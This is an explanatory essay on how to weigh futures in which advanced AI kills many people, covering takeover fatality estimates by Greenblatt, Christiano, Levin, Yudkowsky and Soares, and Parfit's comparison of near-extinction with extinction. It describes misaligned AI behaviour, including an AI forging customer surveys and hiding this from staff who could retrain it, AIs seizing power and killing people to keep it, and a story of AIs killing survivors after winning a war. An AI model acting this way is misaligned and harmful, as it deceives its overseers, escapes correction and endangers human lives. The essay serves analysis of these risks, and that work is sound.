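# Judging futures in which advanced AI kills large numbers of people: which outcomes count as good

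## What is being compared, and three meanings of "good"

Some AI researchers and developers think advanced artificial intelligence could kill a large share of humanity, and a few think it will probably kill everyone. The futures they describe differ in more than the number of dead. Survivors might live well or miserably under AI rule, and they might or might not regain control. If nobody survives, machines might build a civilisation of their own or leave the planet empty. Philosophers, forecasters and people in the AI industry compare these futures to help decide which dangers to work on first and how much danger a company or government should be allowed to impose on everyone else.

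The question is relevant in late 2026 because people who work on AI put high probabilities on the worst outcome. In October, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Figures like his are personal judgements, and Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support them.

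### The outcomes

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. For example, it might plan better than any general, argue better than any lawyer and do a decade of drug research in a month. Nobody has built one. The usual explanation of how it could arrive quickly is that once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, each improvement yields more and better researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. In November he told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

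An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers train an AI largely by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by programming its aims directly, so what it comes to pursue may only resemble what they wanted. Suppose a company trains an AI to keep customers satisfied, measures satisfaction by survey, and the AI ends up pursuing high survey scores. While the AI is weak, it does good work because that is the easiest way to get a high score. With more power, it could forge the surveys and hide the forgery from the staff who might retrain it. Christiano fears this pattern on a larger scale, with AI agents that seek power and resources and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

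In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, who have neither freely given it nor sold it. For example, AI systems that already run most of the world's weapons, banks and power grids might all stop taking orders at once, with nobody able to switch them off. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* excludes cases where AIs buy power from humans in deals the AIs largely honour, and cases where some group of humans controls the AIs. If a dictator uses an obedient superintelligence to rule the world, that is a human takeover, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats as a separate danger.

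Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive. An AI could cause it by releasing several engineered diseases at once or, without any hostility, by expanding its factories until the oceans boil. Redwood Research uses a different definition, which affects how to read its figures. It counts as dead anyone whom an AI rewires, without informed consent, into an extremely different person. It does not count people who agree to uploading, in which a computer scans the brain and runs it as software. It speaks of extinction only if the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. *Homo sapiens* could therefore disappear through voluntary uploading without the takeover having killed anyone in Redwood Research's sense. Redwood Research would also call humanity extinct if an AI had rewired everyone to adore it, even though eight billion people were still biologically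 alive.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. This could happen without anyone dying. People might live comfortably on a protected Earth, with excellent doctors and plenty to do, while AI systems make every major decision and no vote, strike or revolt could ever change that.

Many published probabilities combine disempowerment and extinction. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about "humanity's downfall" before 2050, which it defined as extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic respondents, three mathematics professors, answered 60–80%, while others thought the risk was low or that nobody knows enough to estimate it. Hamza Faisal's *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss'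 on Survival by 2030* (2026) reports a late November estimate by Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. Jurkovic wrote that without a substantial slowdown, humanity has about even odds of being "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030. In September, Christiano estimated a 4% risk of irreversible loss of control within one year and 15% within three, and added that most people could die if humans lose control of a superintelligence. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk of takeover or disempowerment looked more like 10% than 1%. None of these figures is a forecast of how many people would die, since humans could lose control without everyone dying.

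An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make reform permanently impossible would qualify, even if it took power without violence. If a plague killed most of humanity but the survivors rebuilt, and their descendants did roughly what they would have done anyway, that would not be an existential catastrophe. Calling an event an existential catastrophe therefore indicates little about how many people died. It also depends on a view of what humanity's potential is, and people disagree about that.

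### What the comparisons turn on

The possible futures need ranking because there are more than two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the common belief that either developers fail to align AI and humanity loses power permanently, or they succeed and the aligned AI solves every remaining problem. An aligned superintelligence could still serve a tyrant, new weapons could do their damage before aligned superintelligence exists to help, and societies could make bad decisions about who owns the resources of space or what rights digital minds have. Outcomes also vary if developers fail to align AI, since a takeover might kill nobody, everybody or any number in between.

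Two of the main things people compare in such futures are the number of deaths among people now alive and the condition of the survivors. Redwood Research guesses that about half of the people now alive would die, on average across takeover scenarios. The survivors' condition includes their health, company and freedom, and whether anything they do still affects what happens next. People could survive in very different conditions. For example, Redwood Research considers an AI that destroys the biosphere but keeps humans alive in a shelter. Those people would count as survivors, as would the residents of a well-run city.

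The remaining quantity is the value of the long-run future, meaning everything that happens after the people now alive are gone. It depends on how many beings live, how well their lives go and for how long, on Earth and possibly far beyond it. Optimists about space settlement think nearly all value lies in this future because it could be so long and so large.

These quantities can vary independently. An AI might keep every living human safe on a small part of what it controls and fill the rest of the reachable universe with something worthless, or with suffering. Or a war against AI might kill billions but leave the survivors free and their descendants with an excellent future.

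### Three claims in one word

The decimation case is a hypothetical future in which an AI seizes power and kills a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, to break resistance. It then governs well. It ends poverty, cures most diseases, runs fair courts and keeps the peace for thousands of years. Nobody can remove it. Is this a good outcome?

This world is good in itself if, considered alone, what is good in it outweighs what is bad. Thousands of years of healthy, peaceful lives count heavily in its favor, while 800 million killings and the permanent end of self-government count against it. Someone who cares only about how lives feel from the inside may well say that it is good. Others may disagree because they think that being ruled without recourse spoils even a pleasant life, or that no amount of later happiness can make up for a massacre.

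Whether the decimation case is better than the realistic alternatives depends on what those alternatives are. On almost any view, it is better than the death of everyone and worse than a world where developers wait twenty years and then build safe AI. The interesting comparisons involve chance. Suppose that without this AI there is a 50% chance that some other AI kills everybody and a 50% chance that all goes well and nobody dies. On average that gamble kills half of humanity, while the decimation case kills a tenth. If the chance that everyone dies were 5% instead, the gamble would kill a twentieth on average, half as many as the decimation case. The average number of deaths is the same when that chance is 10%. Two people with identical values could therefore disagree about whether the decimation case is "good" just because one is more pessimistic about AI. They could also agree on the odds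 and still disagree, if one would accept extra deaths for a chance at a free future.

Whether anyone may cause or risk the decimation case is a question about acts. A developer who switched the system on knowing what it would do would be responsible for killing 800 million people who had not consented. Many people would call that forbidden even if the most likely alternative were worse. They would also say that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for his organs to save five patients, even though five people surviving is a better result than one.

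The verdict also depends on the act that leads to the outcome. One laboratory might release a system after careful testing, believing the chance of disaster to be one in a billion. Another might accept a one-in-ten chance because a rival could release one first. Both decisions might lead to the same massacre, but hardly anyone would blame the laboratories equally. Similarly, a general may be right to leave the AI in power years after the takeover if an uprising would probably fail and kill another billion people, but that would not show that anyone had been right to build the AI.

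People easily confuse these claims, most often moving from "better than what I expected" to "good" and then to "worth the risk". An engineer who expects extinction may call the decimation case a good outcome out of relief. The remark is reasonable as a comparison with extinction, but it does not show that building the machine is permissible, or give someone who thinks extinction unlikely a reason to welcome the result.

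### Ranking outcomes and judging acts

A value theory, or axiology, is an account of which states of the world are better than others. Two value theories matter most for futures like these, and simple arithmetic shows how they differ. Each person gets a number for how well their life goes as a whole, which is positive if the life is worth living for that person and negative if it contains so much suffering that it is not.

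On a person-affecting view, how good an outcome is depends on how it affects particular people, here those now alive. In the simplest version, we add up the numbers for the about eight billion people alive today, and the future with the larger sum is better. A child born in 2090 is not counted. Other versions give weight to future people, or to those who will exist whatever anyone decides, but the version limited to the living is the easiest to distinguish from its rival.

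On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing, whoever has it. The total includes everyone who ever lives, as well as animals and machines if they can fare well or badly. A happy life that begins in a thousand years adds as much as an equally happy life today, and a life of torment subtracts from the total.

The two views often agree. For example, both rank the decimation case above a future in which everyone dies and nothing follows. They disagree about the following two futures. In the first, an extended version of the decimation case, another 100 billion people live good lives under the AI before humanity dies out. In the second, humans defeat the AI in a war that kills half of everyone now alive, about four billion people, and ten trillion people then live good lives. Survivors fare equally well in both. The person-affecting view favours the first future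 because 3.2 billion more of the people now alive survive. The total view favours the second because it adds roughly 3,100 good lives for each additional death. If the ten trillion later lives were instead full of suffering, the war would be even worse on the total view than on the person-affecting view. The philosopher Derek Parfit's famous comparison between the death of nearly everyone and the death of everyone also depends on how much weight later lives deserve.

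A ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself settle what anyone should do. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome, weighting each possible result by its probability. Others accept the ranking but limit how people may pursue better outcomes, for example by forbidding them to kill the innocent or requiring consent from those who bear a risk. Someone who holds the total view along with a strict ban on killing would regard the war's outcome as far better than the AI's rule, but would still refuse to start the war if that meant killing people who had no part in the conflict. A person-affecting consequentialist who expected rival AIs to kill a third of humanity might switch on the machine that kills a tenth.

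## How many people would die if AI took control

Redwood Research's guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive comes from Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. But he puts a number on most of his steps, so readers who disagree with a number can change it and see how the total changes.

Greenblatt's figure assumes that AI has already succeeded in taking over. Someone who accepts it and thinks a takeover is 10% likely should expect takeover to kill 5% of humanity on average, or about 400 million people. He leaves out futures in which digital post-humans, such as people who now run as software, hold an appreciable share of the power. He counts drastic rewiring as death, but notes that people could also meet other fates as bad as death, which he does not count.

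### Greenblatt's three causes of death

Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion would be the largest cause of death. An AI with effectively all power would probably build factories, mines and power plants far faster than humans ever have. This could boil the oceans, or the AI might take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. He thinks everyone would die if nothing in the AI's aims favoured keeping people alive and nobody else gave it a reason to.

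So he has to guess how likely the AI is to have a reason to spare people. He gives an 85% chance that it cares at least slightly about human survival, and a 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough to save people. The chance that slight concern exists and saves people is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8). He also gives a 30% chance that the AI cares enough to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to human survival. Strong concern would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which reduces the risk a little more. He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. On average, he expects it to kill about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that average, other cases where a high fraction dies for 7,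 and cases where fewer die for another 7.

An AI might also kill to gain or keep power. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most people or almost nobody, and that a weaker AI would probably kill more. An AI only slightly ahead of humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, while one far ahead might disarm everyone with little violence. Failed attempts could also kill many people. If many rogue AIs exist in different situations, at least one is more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic. Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the struggle for power kills 25% of people on average and everyone in 5% of cases.

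Some Redwood Research readers thought this too low. One argued that nearly any AI still vulnerable to humans would do better with humans gone. Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding killing is often the plotters' best strategy. He pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the AI builds up control gradually and an early massacre would only have provoked a stronger response. His critics replied that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule or hope to avoid sanctions, and that an AI with robots needs neither subjects nor foreign customers. They are probably right about these motives, but a weak AI still has a tactical reason not to start a war it might lose, whatever it wants to do with people afterwards.

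The remaining cause is an AI that wants to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. AI training data is full of material about humans, so an AI could end up with distorted aims involving them, such as wanting everyone's approval. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive. He guesses an 8% chance of many deaths from this cause, including a 4% chance of extinction.

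The three extinction figures combine to about 23%, since the 5% applies only where industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die, which roughly matches his earlier guesses. Excluding extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the struggle for power about 21%. If the two are independent, 66% of people survive both (0.84 × 0.79), and active killing slightly lowers that share. Combining a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance that 35% die gives an average of 51% of people killed.

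Of the roughly four billion expected deaths, about two billion come from the one case in four where nobody survives. The rest come from futures that range from a takeover that kills almost nobody to one that leaves only a small group of survivors. The average therefore does not mean that half of humanity dying is the most likely result.

### Why sparing people would be cheap

Greenblatt argues for an 85% chance of concern, even from an AI that has just seized the world, because acting on that concern would use almost none of its resources. Keeping physical humans alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could gather resources from other galaxies for billions of years, and one month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. Greenblatt estimates that the delay would lose well under a billionth of what AIs will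 eventually control. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil, though probably still less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

If sparing humans takes so small a share of an AI's resources, a very weak reason to do it could be enough. Christiano made the same point in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano wrote that most societies would spend much more than that on many things, including preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

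The AI's own aims might give it a reason to spare people. Training could leave it with some respect for the wishes of existing beings, alongside whatever led it to take over. Greenblatt compares this with humans finding aliens on a planet that humans could put to better use. Even people who want as much happiness in the universe as possible probably wouldn't kill the aliens when they would give up so little by leaving them alone.

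Others might also reward the AI for sparing people. It could eventually meet aliens who care what happened to humanity. Greenblatt also takes acausal trade seriously, in which parties who never communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. For example, a distant civilisation that kept control of its own AI might commit to doing something useful for AIs that spare their makers. An AI that predicted this would have a reason to spare humans. In Christiano's version, people who survived somewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken control, then give resources to the ones that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind.

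Greenblatt lists several ways in which slight concern could fail to save anyone:

- The AI might be impatient. If it mainly wanted results this year, a lost month would be a serious cost. But an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans.
- Several AIs might be racing each other. The delay would cost them almost nothing as a group, but any AI that slowed down alone could lose a large share to its rivals.
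- The AI might never get around to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities that have little to do with their main work, and a very capable AI might be too.

He also accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged across the universe would have no concern for humans, since they would just be using material that it could arrange better.

### Whether the AI would pay anything at all

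Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works with Soares at MIRI, agrees that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap so that sunlight still reaches Earth, it would have to give up about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's energy. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not leave the gap just because it easily could, as Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to.

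Yudkowsky is arguing here against people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because space is so big. He is right that they have no argument, since an AI that would lose little by sparing Earth still needs a reason to spare it. Greenblatt thinks the AI will probably have a reason, because it will want humans to survive at least slightly. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted it, but he and Greenblatt disagree about how likely the AI is to want humans to survive.

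Yudkowsky also explains why humans could not count on trading with an AI for the sunlight they need. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it does comparatively well. But this result assumes that both countries continue to exist. When cars arrived, people sent many horses to the glue factory because the horses' work was worth less than the hay they ate. Similarly, if an AI could make more from the sunlight than humans could make and sell to it, it would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading with them.

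Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill everyone for several independent reasons. Using up the Sun's output would freeze the Earth. Living things contain energy worth collecting, as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect. Humans who have built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. He thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In the *Resources for Chapter 5* that accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky also write that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount.

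A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a better objection to the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could like having humans around but like a galaxy full of something else far more, and choose the galaxy every time.

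Greenblatt replied that an AI might care about humans in one of two ways. It might be willing to give up a small share of whatever it has, or only a fixed amount of value. He predicts that it would give up a share. If the amount is fixed, humans lose once the AI recognizes how much a galaxy is worth. His opponents answer that people think in shares because human minds are poor with large numbers, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to do the same. Neither side has evidence from an AI in anything like this position. The objection at least shows that "caring slightly" is too vague to support an 85% probability without a further guess about how the AI makes trade-offs.

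An AI that cares slightly about humans might also care about the wrong thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation and dispose of the originals, which he counts as killing them. He compares this with people who preserve nature but change it to suit their own taste, perhaps by ending the suffering of wild animals. People also disagree about whether being uploaded from a brain scan counts as death. One of Greenblatt's commenters thought it reasonable for an AI to upload people without asking, if they would be glad of it after a month's thought, and reasonable not to call that death. Because of such disagreements, two forecasters could picture the same future and report very different death tolls.

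Optimists and pessimists differ largely over how likely the AI is to have a reason to spare people. Greenblatt put that chance at 85%, while one reader of Redwood Research's notes put it at 10–15%. Using the reader's figure instead of Greenblatt's raises the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people from about 25% to about 90%. Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at only about 35%. He put the chance that trade would supply enough motivation at about 75%, provided that the AI takes acausal trade (bargains with beings nobody has met) seriously and nobody outbids those who want people spared. If both conditions certainly held and the two reasons were independent, the chance that the AI had at least one would be 84%, almost his original figure. If there were only an even chance that the conditions held, it would be 59%, so a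 good deal of the optimism depends on acausal trade.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain than the title of their book suggests. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" but do not claim complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares conceded that he had not thought much about the question and was not arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future in something like an alien zoo. Such a future mattered little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe.

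Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than 99%. He thinks three other causes are more likely than pure indifference. He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely, because an AI that moves a few days faster than its rivals might gain a much larger share of everything, even if AIs as a whole gain nothing from the speed. Weak AIs might also kill people during the takeover, by carrying out threats or because they cannot otherwise make humans harmless. Or an AI might have a particular goal that humans obstruct, such as turning the Earth into one data centre. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, since he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

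### Few deaths, or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt's estimate and expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

Levin doubts that billions of people would die passively as a by-product of factory building. People who saw that the oceans were going to boil would fight desperately. They would either win before the AI gained a decisive lead or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. During a pandemic, hospitals keep the death rate low, but once they are full it can jump more than tenfold. Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the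 fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and only a few kill roughly a third or half of the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as coolly as Greenblatt assumes. When current AIs defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

The argument about resistance is good and weakens Greenblatt's picture of billions dying while the survivors look on. The airliner comparison is less convincing. Wars and plagues have often killed a few percent or a third of a population, and a takeover that involves fighting might resemble them more than a plane hitting a mountain.

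Levin calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. This figure follows if takeovers are exactly the cases in his 29% and 8% groups, and if half of humanity dies on average in the 8% group (29 plus 4 is 33, and 33/37 is about 89%). No takeover would then kill fewer than 1% of people, but Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill almost no one. If 10 points of the remaining 63% were takeovers that killed no one, Levin's average would fall to about 70%. He and Greenblatt may therefore disagree partly about what counts as a takeover.

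### Mass death without a takeover

AI could also lead to the death of nearly everyone without seizing power. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort such disasters by who intended to kill: no one, a state, an institution such as a company, a small number of individuals, or an AI. They illustrate each category with a story but give no probabilities. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates.

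In their unintentional story, robots gain legal rights, take nearly all the jobs and win elections. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people can no longer afford food. The robots gain power through markets and votes rather than by seizing it, so Greenblatt's figure probably would not cover these deaths. In the story about states, governments give armed drones fixed rules for retaliation, and each automatic response sets off a larger one. In the story about institutions, robotics companies go to war with their own governments, and one of them releases a weapon it cannot control. In the story about individuals, a small group that wants humanity extinct uses AI to plan and rehearse an attack.

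In the story in which an AI intends to kill, two AI systems take over by winning a war with the help of human allies, then give the survivors pleasant and entertaining lives. The systems kill the survivors only after building an economy that can run without people. Anyone who counted the dead a year after the war would have thought the survivors were safe. Greenblatt partly avoids this mistake by counting deaths over 300 years.

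An estimate of all deaths from AI would have to include deaths from takeovers and deaths that AI causes in other ways. Preventing takeovers would not rule out those other deaths.

### What the numbers are worth

All these figures are judgements. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so nobody can check whether takeovers usually kill half of the population. The closest thing to data is how often events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI have ended badly. Freitas-Groff collects several groups of such events in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do roughly everything a person can, and he considers versions that exceed human ability.

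One group contains species that met a much cleverer newcomer, mainly animals that met humans. Between 0% and 67% of them died out, depending on which animals are counted, with a weighted average of about 7%. Another group contains supposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids and bioweapons, where the average chance of extinction is about 0.005%. A third contains inventions that seemed threatening when they were new. None of them has killed everyone, so the estimate has to start from an assumed probability, which is lowered for each invention that humanity has survived. If humanity had survived 49 such inventions, the formula would give a 1% chance that the next one kills everyone, but that figure depends largely on the starting assumption.

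Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the groups, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. His average estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control are much higher, from 16% to 26%. He describes the exercise as rough and recommends adjusting the results by intuition. The comparisons give some reason to think that AI could gain a lot of control without killing everyone. But a forecaster who compares AI to humans arriving among mammoths can get a much higher estimate of the risk than one who compares it to other inventions.

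The following table lists the estimates. Those with different conditions cannot be compared directly.

| Who | Estimate | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (Redwood Research) | 25% chance that everyone dies; 50% of people die on average | Misaligned AI takeover |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die | AI takeover |
| Levin | 89% of people die on average | AI takeover |
| Levin | 29% extinction or a tiny remnant; 8% between 1% and 99% die; 63% fewer than 1% die | Superintelligence, with or without a takeover |
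| Soares | Everyone dies (no number) | An AI truly indifferent to humans |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Everyone very probably dies (no number) | A rush to build smarter-than-human AI |
| Freitas-Groff | 0.01% to 17% chance that everyone dies by 2070 | No takeover assumed |

Greenblatt has revised his own estimates several times. In comments on Soares's essay, he first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, then at about a third, and eventually at about 20%. In a comment on his later notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that last figure refers only to industrial expansion, as the context suggests, his total chance of extinction would be a little over 30%. This revision came from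 further thought rather than new observations, and he said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of it.

### Do the differences matter?

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreement about these numbers should change few decisions. By moderate he means the difference between expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people on average and expecting it to kill 90%, or between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction. Those are large gaps, so the claim needs testing.

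A policy that lowered the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save, on average, 20 million of the eight billion or so people now alive if a takeover kills 25% of people, and 72 million if it kills 90%. A government should be willing to spend a great deal to save either number. Either would also justify much larger measures, perhaps even the international treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Christiano says the exact figure matters little to him, because a 10% chance of billions of deaths is already unacceptable. He also cares whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover could prevent without killing anyone. People who put most weight on the long-run future have the same reason to ignore the death toll, unless they think a future run by AI could be good.

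Greenblatt's claim is weaker when two worthwhile policies compete for the same money. Suppose the alternative to a policy against AI takeover is a programme against natural pandemics that would save 40 million lives on average. Someone who counts only people now alive should choose the pandemic programme if a takeover would kill 25% of people, and the policy against takeover if it would kill 90%.

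Greenblatt's claim also fails for measures that would make a takeover less deadly without making it less likely. He notes that such measures could reduce deaths from failed attempts. If he is right that the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, better defences against engineered diseases might save hundreds of millions of people even if AI eventually took control. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI that took control would kill everyone, the same defences would only delay those people's deaths.

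The number of people an AI would kill matters most once a takeover is under way. A commander choosing between fighting and surrender would need to know whether the AI would kill everyone or leave most people alive. If it would kill everyone, people lose very little by fighting, even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If it would leave most people alive, a hopeless war could kill billions who would otherwise have survived.

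## Is the death of everyone much worse than the death of almost everyone?

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank peace best and the death of everyone worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the death of 99% (the casualty gap) or the one between the death of 99% and the death of 100% (the extinction gap). He expected most people to think the casualty gap is greater, because it contains 99 of every 100 deaths, but he thought the extinction gap was "very much greater". Coghlan quotes this passage in *What’s The Worst That Could Happen?*.

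Greenblatt thinks about a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone. Suppose a government could guarantee that 1% of people would survive in those cases. It would save 80 million people, while more than 7.9 billion others died. This would prevent a hundredth of the disaster if only the deaths matter, but nearly all of it if Parfit's reasoning applies.

### Parfit's arithmetic

Parfit's claim depends on what would have happened after the war. Pettigrew (2022) quantifies it in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that, in peace, about 10 billion people are alive at any time, which gives 10 billion billion years of human life. After the 99% war, the population drops from 8 billion to 80 million, grows back to 10 billion within a thousand years, and then continues as it would have in peace. Humanity therefore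 loses just under 8,000 billion years of life in the war. It would lose more than 9 billion billion further years through extinction, so the difference between extinction and the 99% war is over a million times the difference between that war and peace.

The argument holds even if humanity's future is far shorter than a billion years. Suppose the population stays tiny for a thousand years after the war and then returns to normal. The extinction gap is still larger as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted more than 2,000 years. If recovery took ten thousand years, humanity would have to last more than 20,000, which is still much less than the roughly 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* has already existed.

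The argument holds only if later centuries are fairly safe. An essay on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog considers a model in which humanity faces the same risk every century. If that risk is 20%, removing all of this century's risk is worth at most five times the value of a single century. Humanity would last only about five centuries on average, so extinction now would cut off a much shorter future.

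Constant extinction risk also changes Parfit's comparison. Suppose recovery from the war takes ten centuries and each century carries the same chance of extinction, with or without the war. At 1% per century, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting through the recovery. The war then destroys about a tenth of the expected future, so the extinction gap is roughly nine times the casualty gap. At 20% per century, the chance of lasting that long is only 11%, and the casualty gap is about eight times the extinction gap. The two gaps are equal when the risk is about 7% per century.

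That threshold is close to some estimates of the actual risk. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk whose median estimate for this century was 6%. If that risk continues indefinitely, the gaps are about the same size. Parfit's enormous difference requires the extra assumption that the danger will fall. It may well do so, perhaps because people learn to control their most dangerous technologies.

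### Going extinct and being extinct

Someone who doubts that unlived lives are a loss can't settle the question by counting years of life. The philosopher Émile Torres sorts the possible positions into three families by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as we separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad to the extent that it made people suffer or killed them early against their will, but people disagree about whether it would also matter that nobody was left.

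If an AI killed everyone over the course of a week, the outcome would get worse as more people died, but views differ on what extinction itself would add. On an equivalence view, it would add nothing, because extinction is bad only through the suffering and early deaths that lead to it. On a further-loss view, it would make the outcome worse still, by an amount that depends on how bad the absence of people is. On a pro-extinctionist view, it would make the outcome less bad, because a world without humans would be better than one where they continue to exist.

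These positions can lead to very different verdicts on AI. Suppose one AI releases engineered diseases that kill everyone painfully within a week. Another persuades everyone, with honest arguments and no pressure, to stop having children, and the last human dies peacefully about 120 years later. Someone with an equivalence view would consider the first outcome the worst catastrophe possible, since it has the most victims, but would not object to the second.

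People who hold equivalence views would disagree about how bad it would be if an AI killed everyone instantly in their sleep. Some agree with the ancient philosopher Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies, because by then there is nobody to harm. They might see nothing bad in painless deaths that no one saw coming. Others think death harms people by taking away the rest of their lives, so they would count eight billion serious harms.

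Jan Narveson reached an equivalence view through a person-affecting form of utilitarianism. He argued that people who are never conceived lose nothing, so humanity dying out would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children. He concluded that people have no duty to keep the species going.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that extinction would not be wrong if it did no involuntary harm to the interests of people now alive, because nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. Her argument is about what people may do, so someone could accept it and still think extinction would be a sad outcome.

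On equivalence views, the casualty gap is much larger than the extinction gap, but perhaps not exactly 99 times larger. People who know that nobody will come after them may suffer in ways that the victims of other disasters do not, which would make extinction worse for each of them. Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value if they expected humanity to end soon. But an AI that killed everyone in an hour would leave little time for such despair, and if 80 million people survived, they might suffer for decades.

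### What else might be lost

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines a case in which no one is killed. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. Would it be bad for history to end this way?

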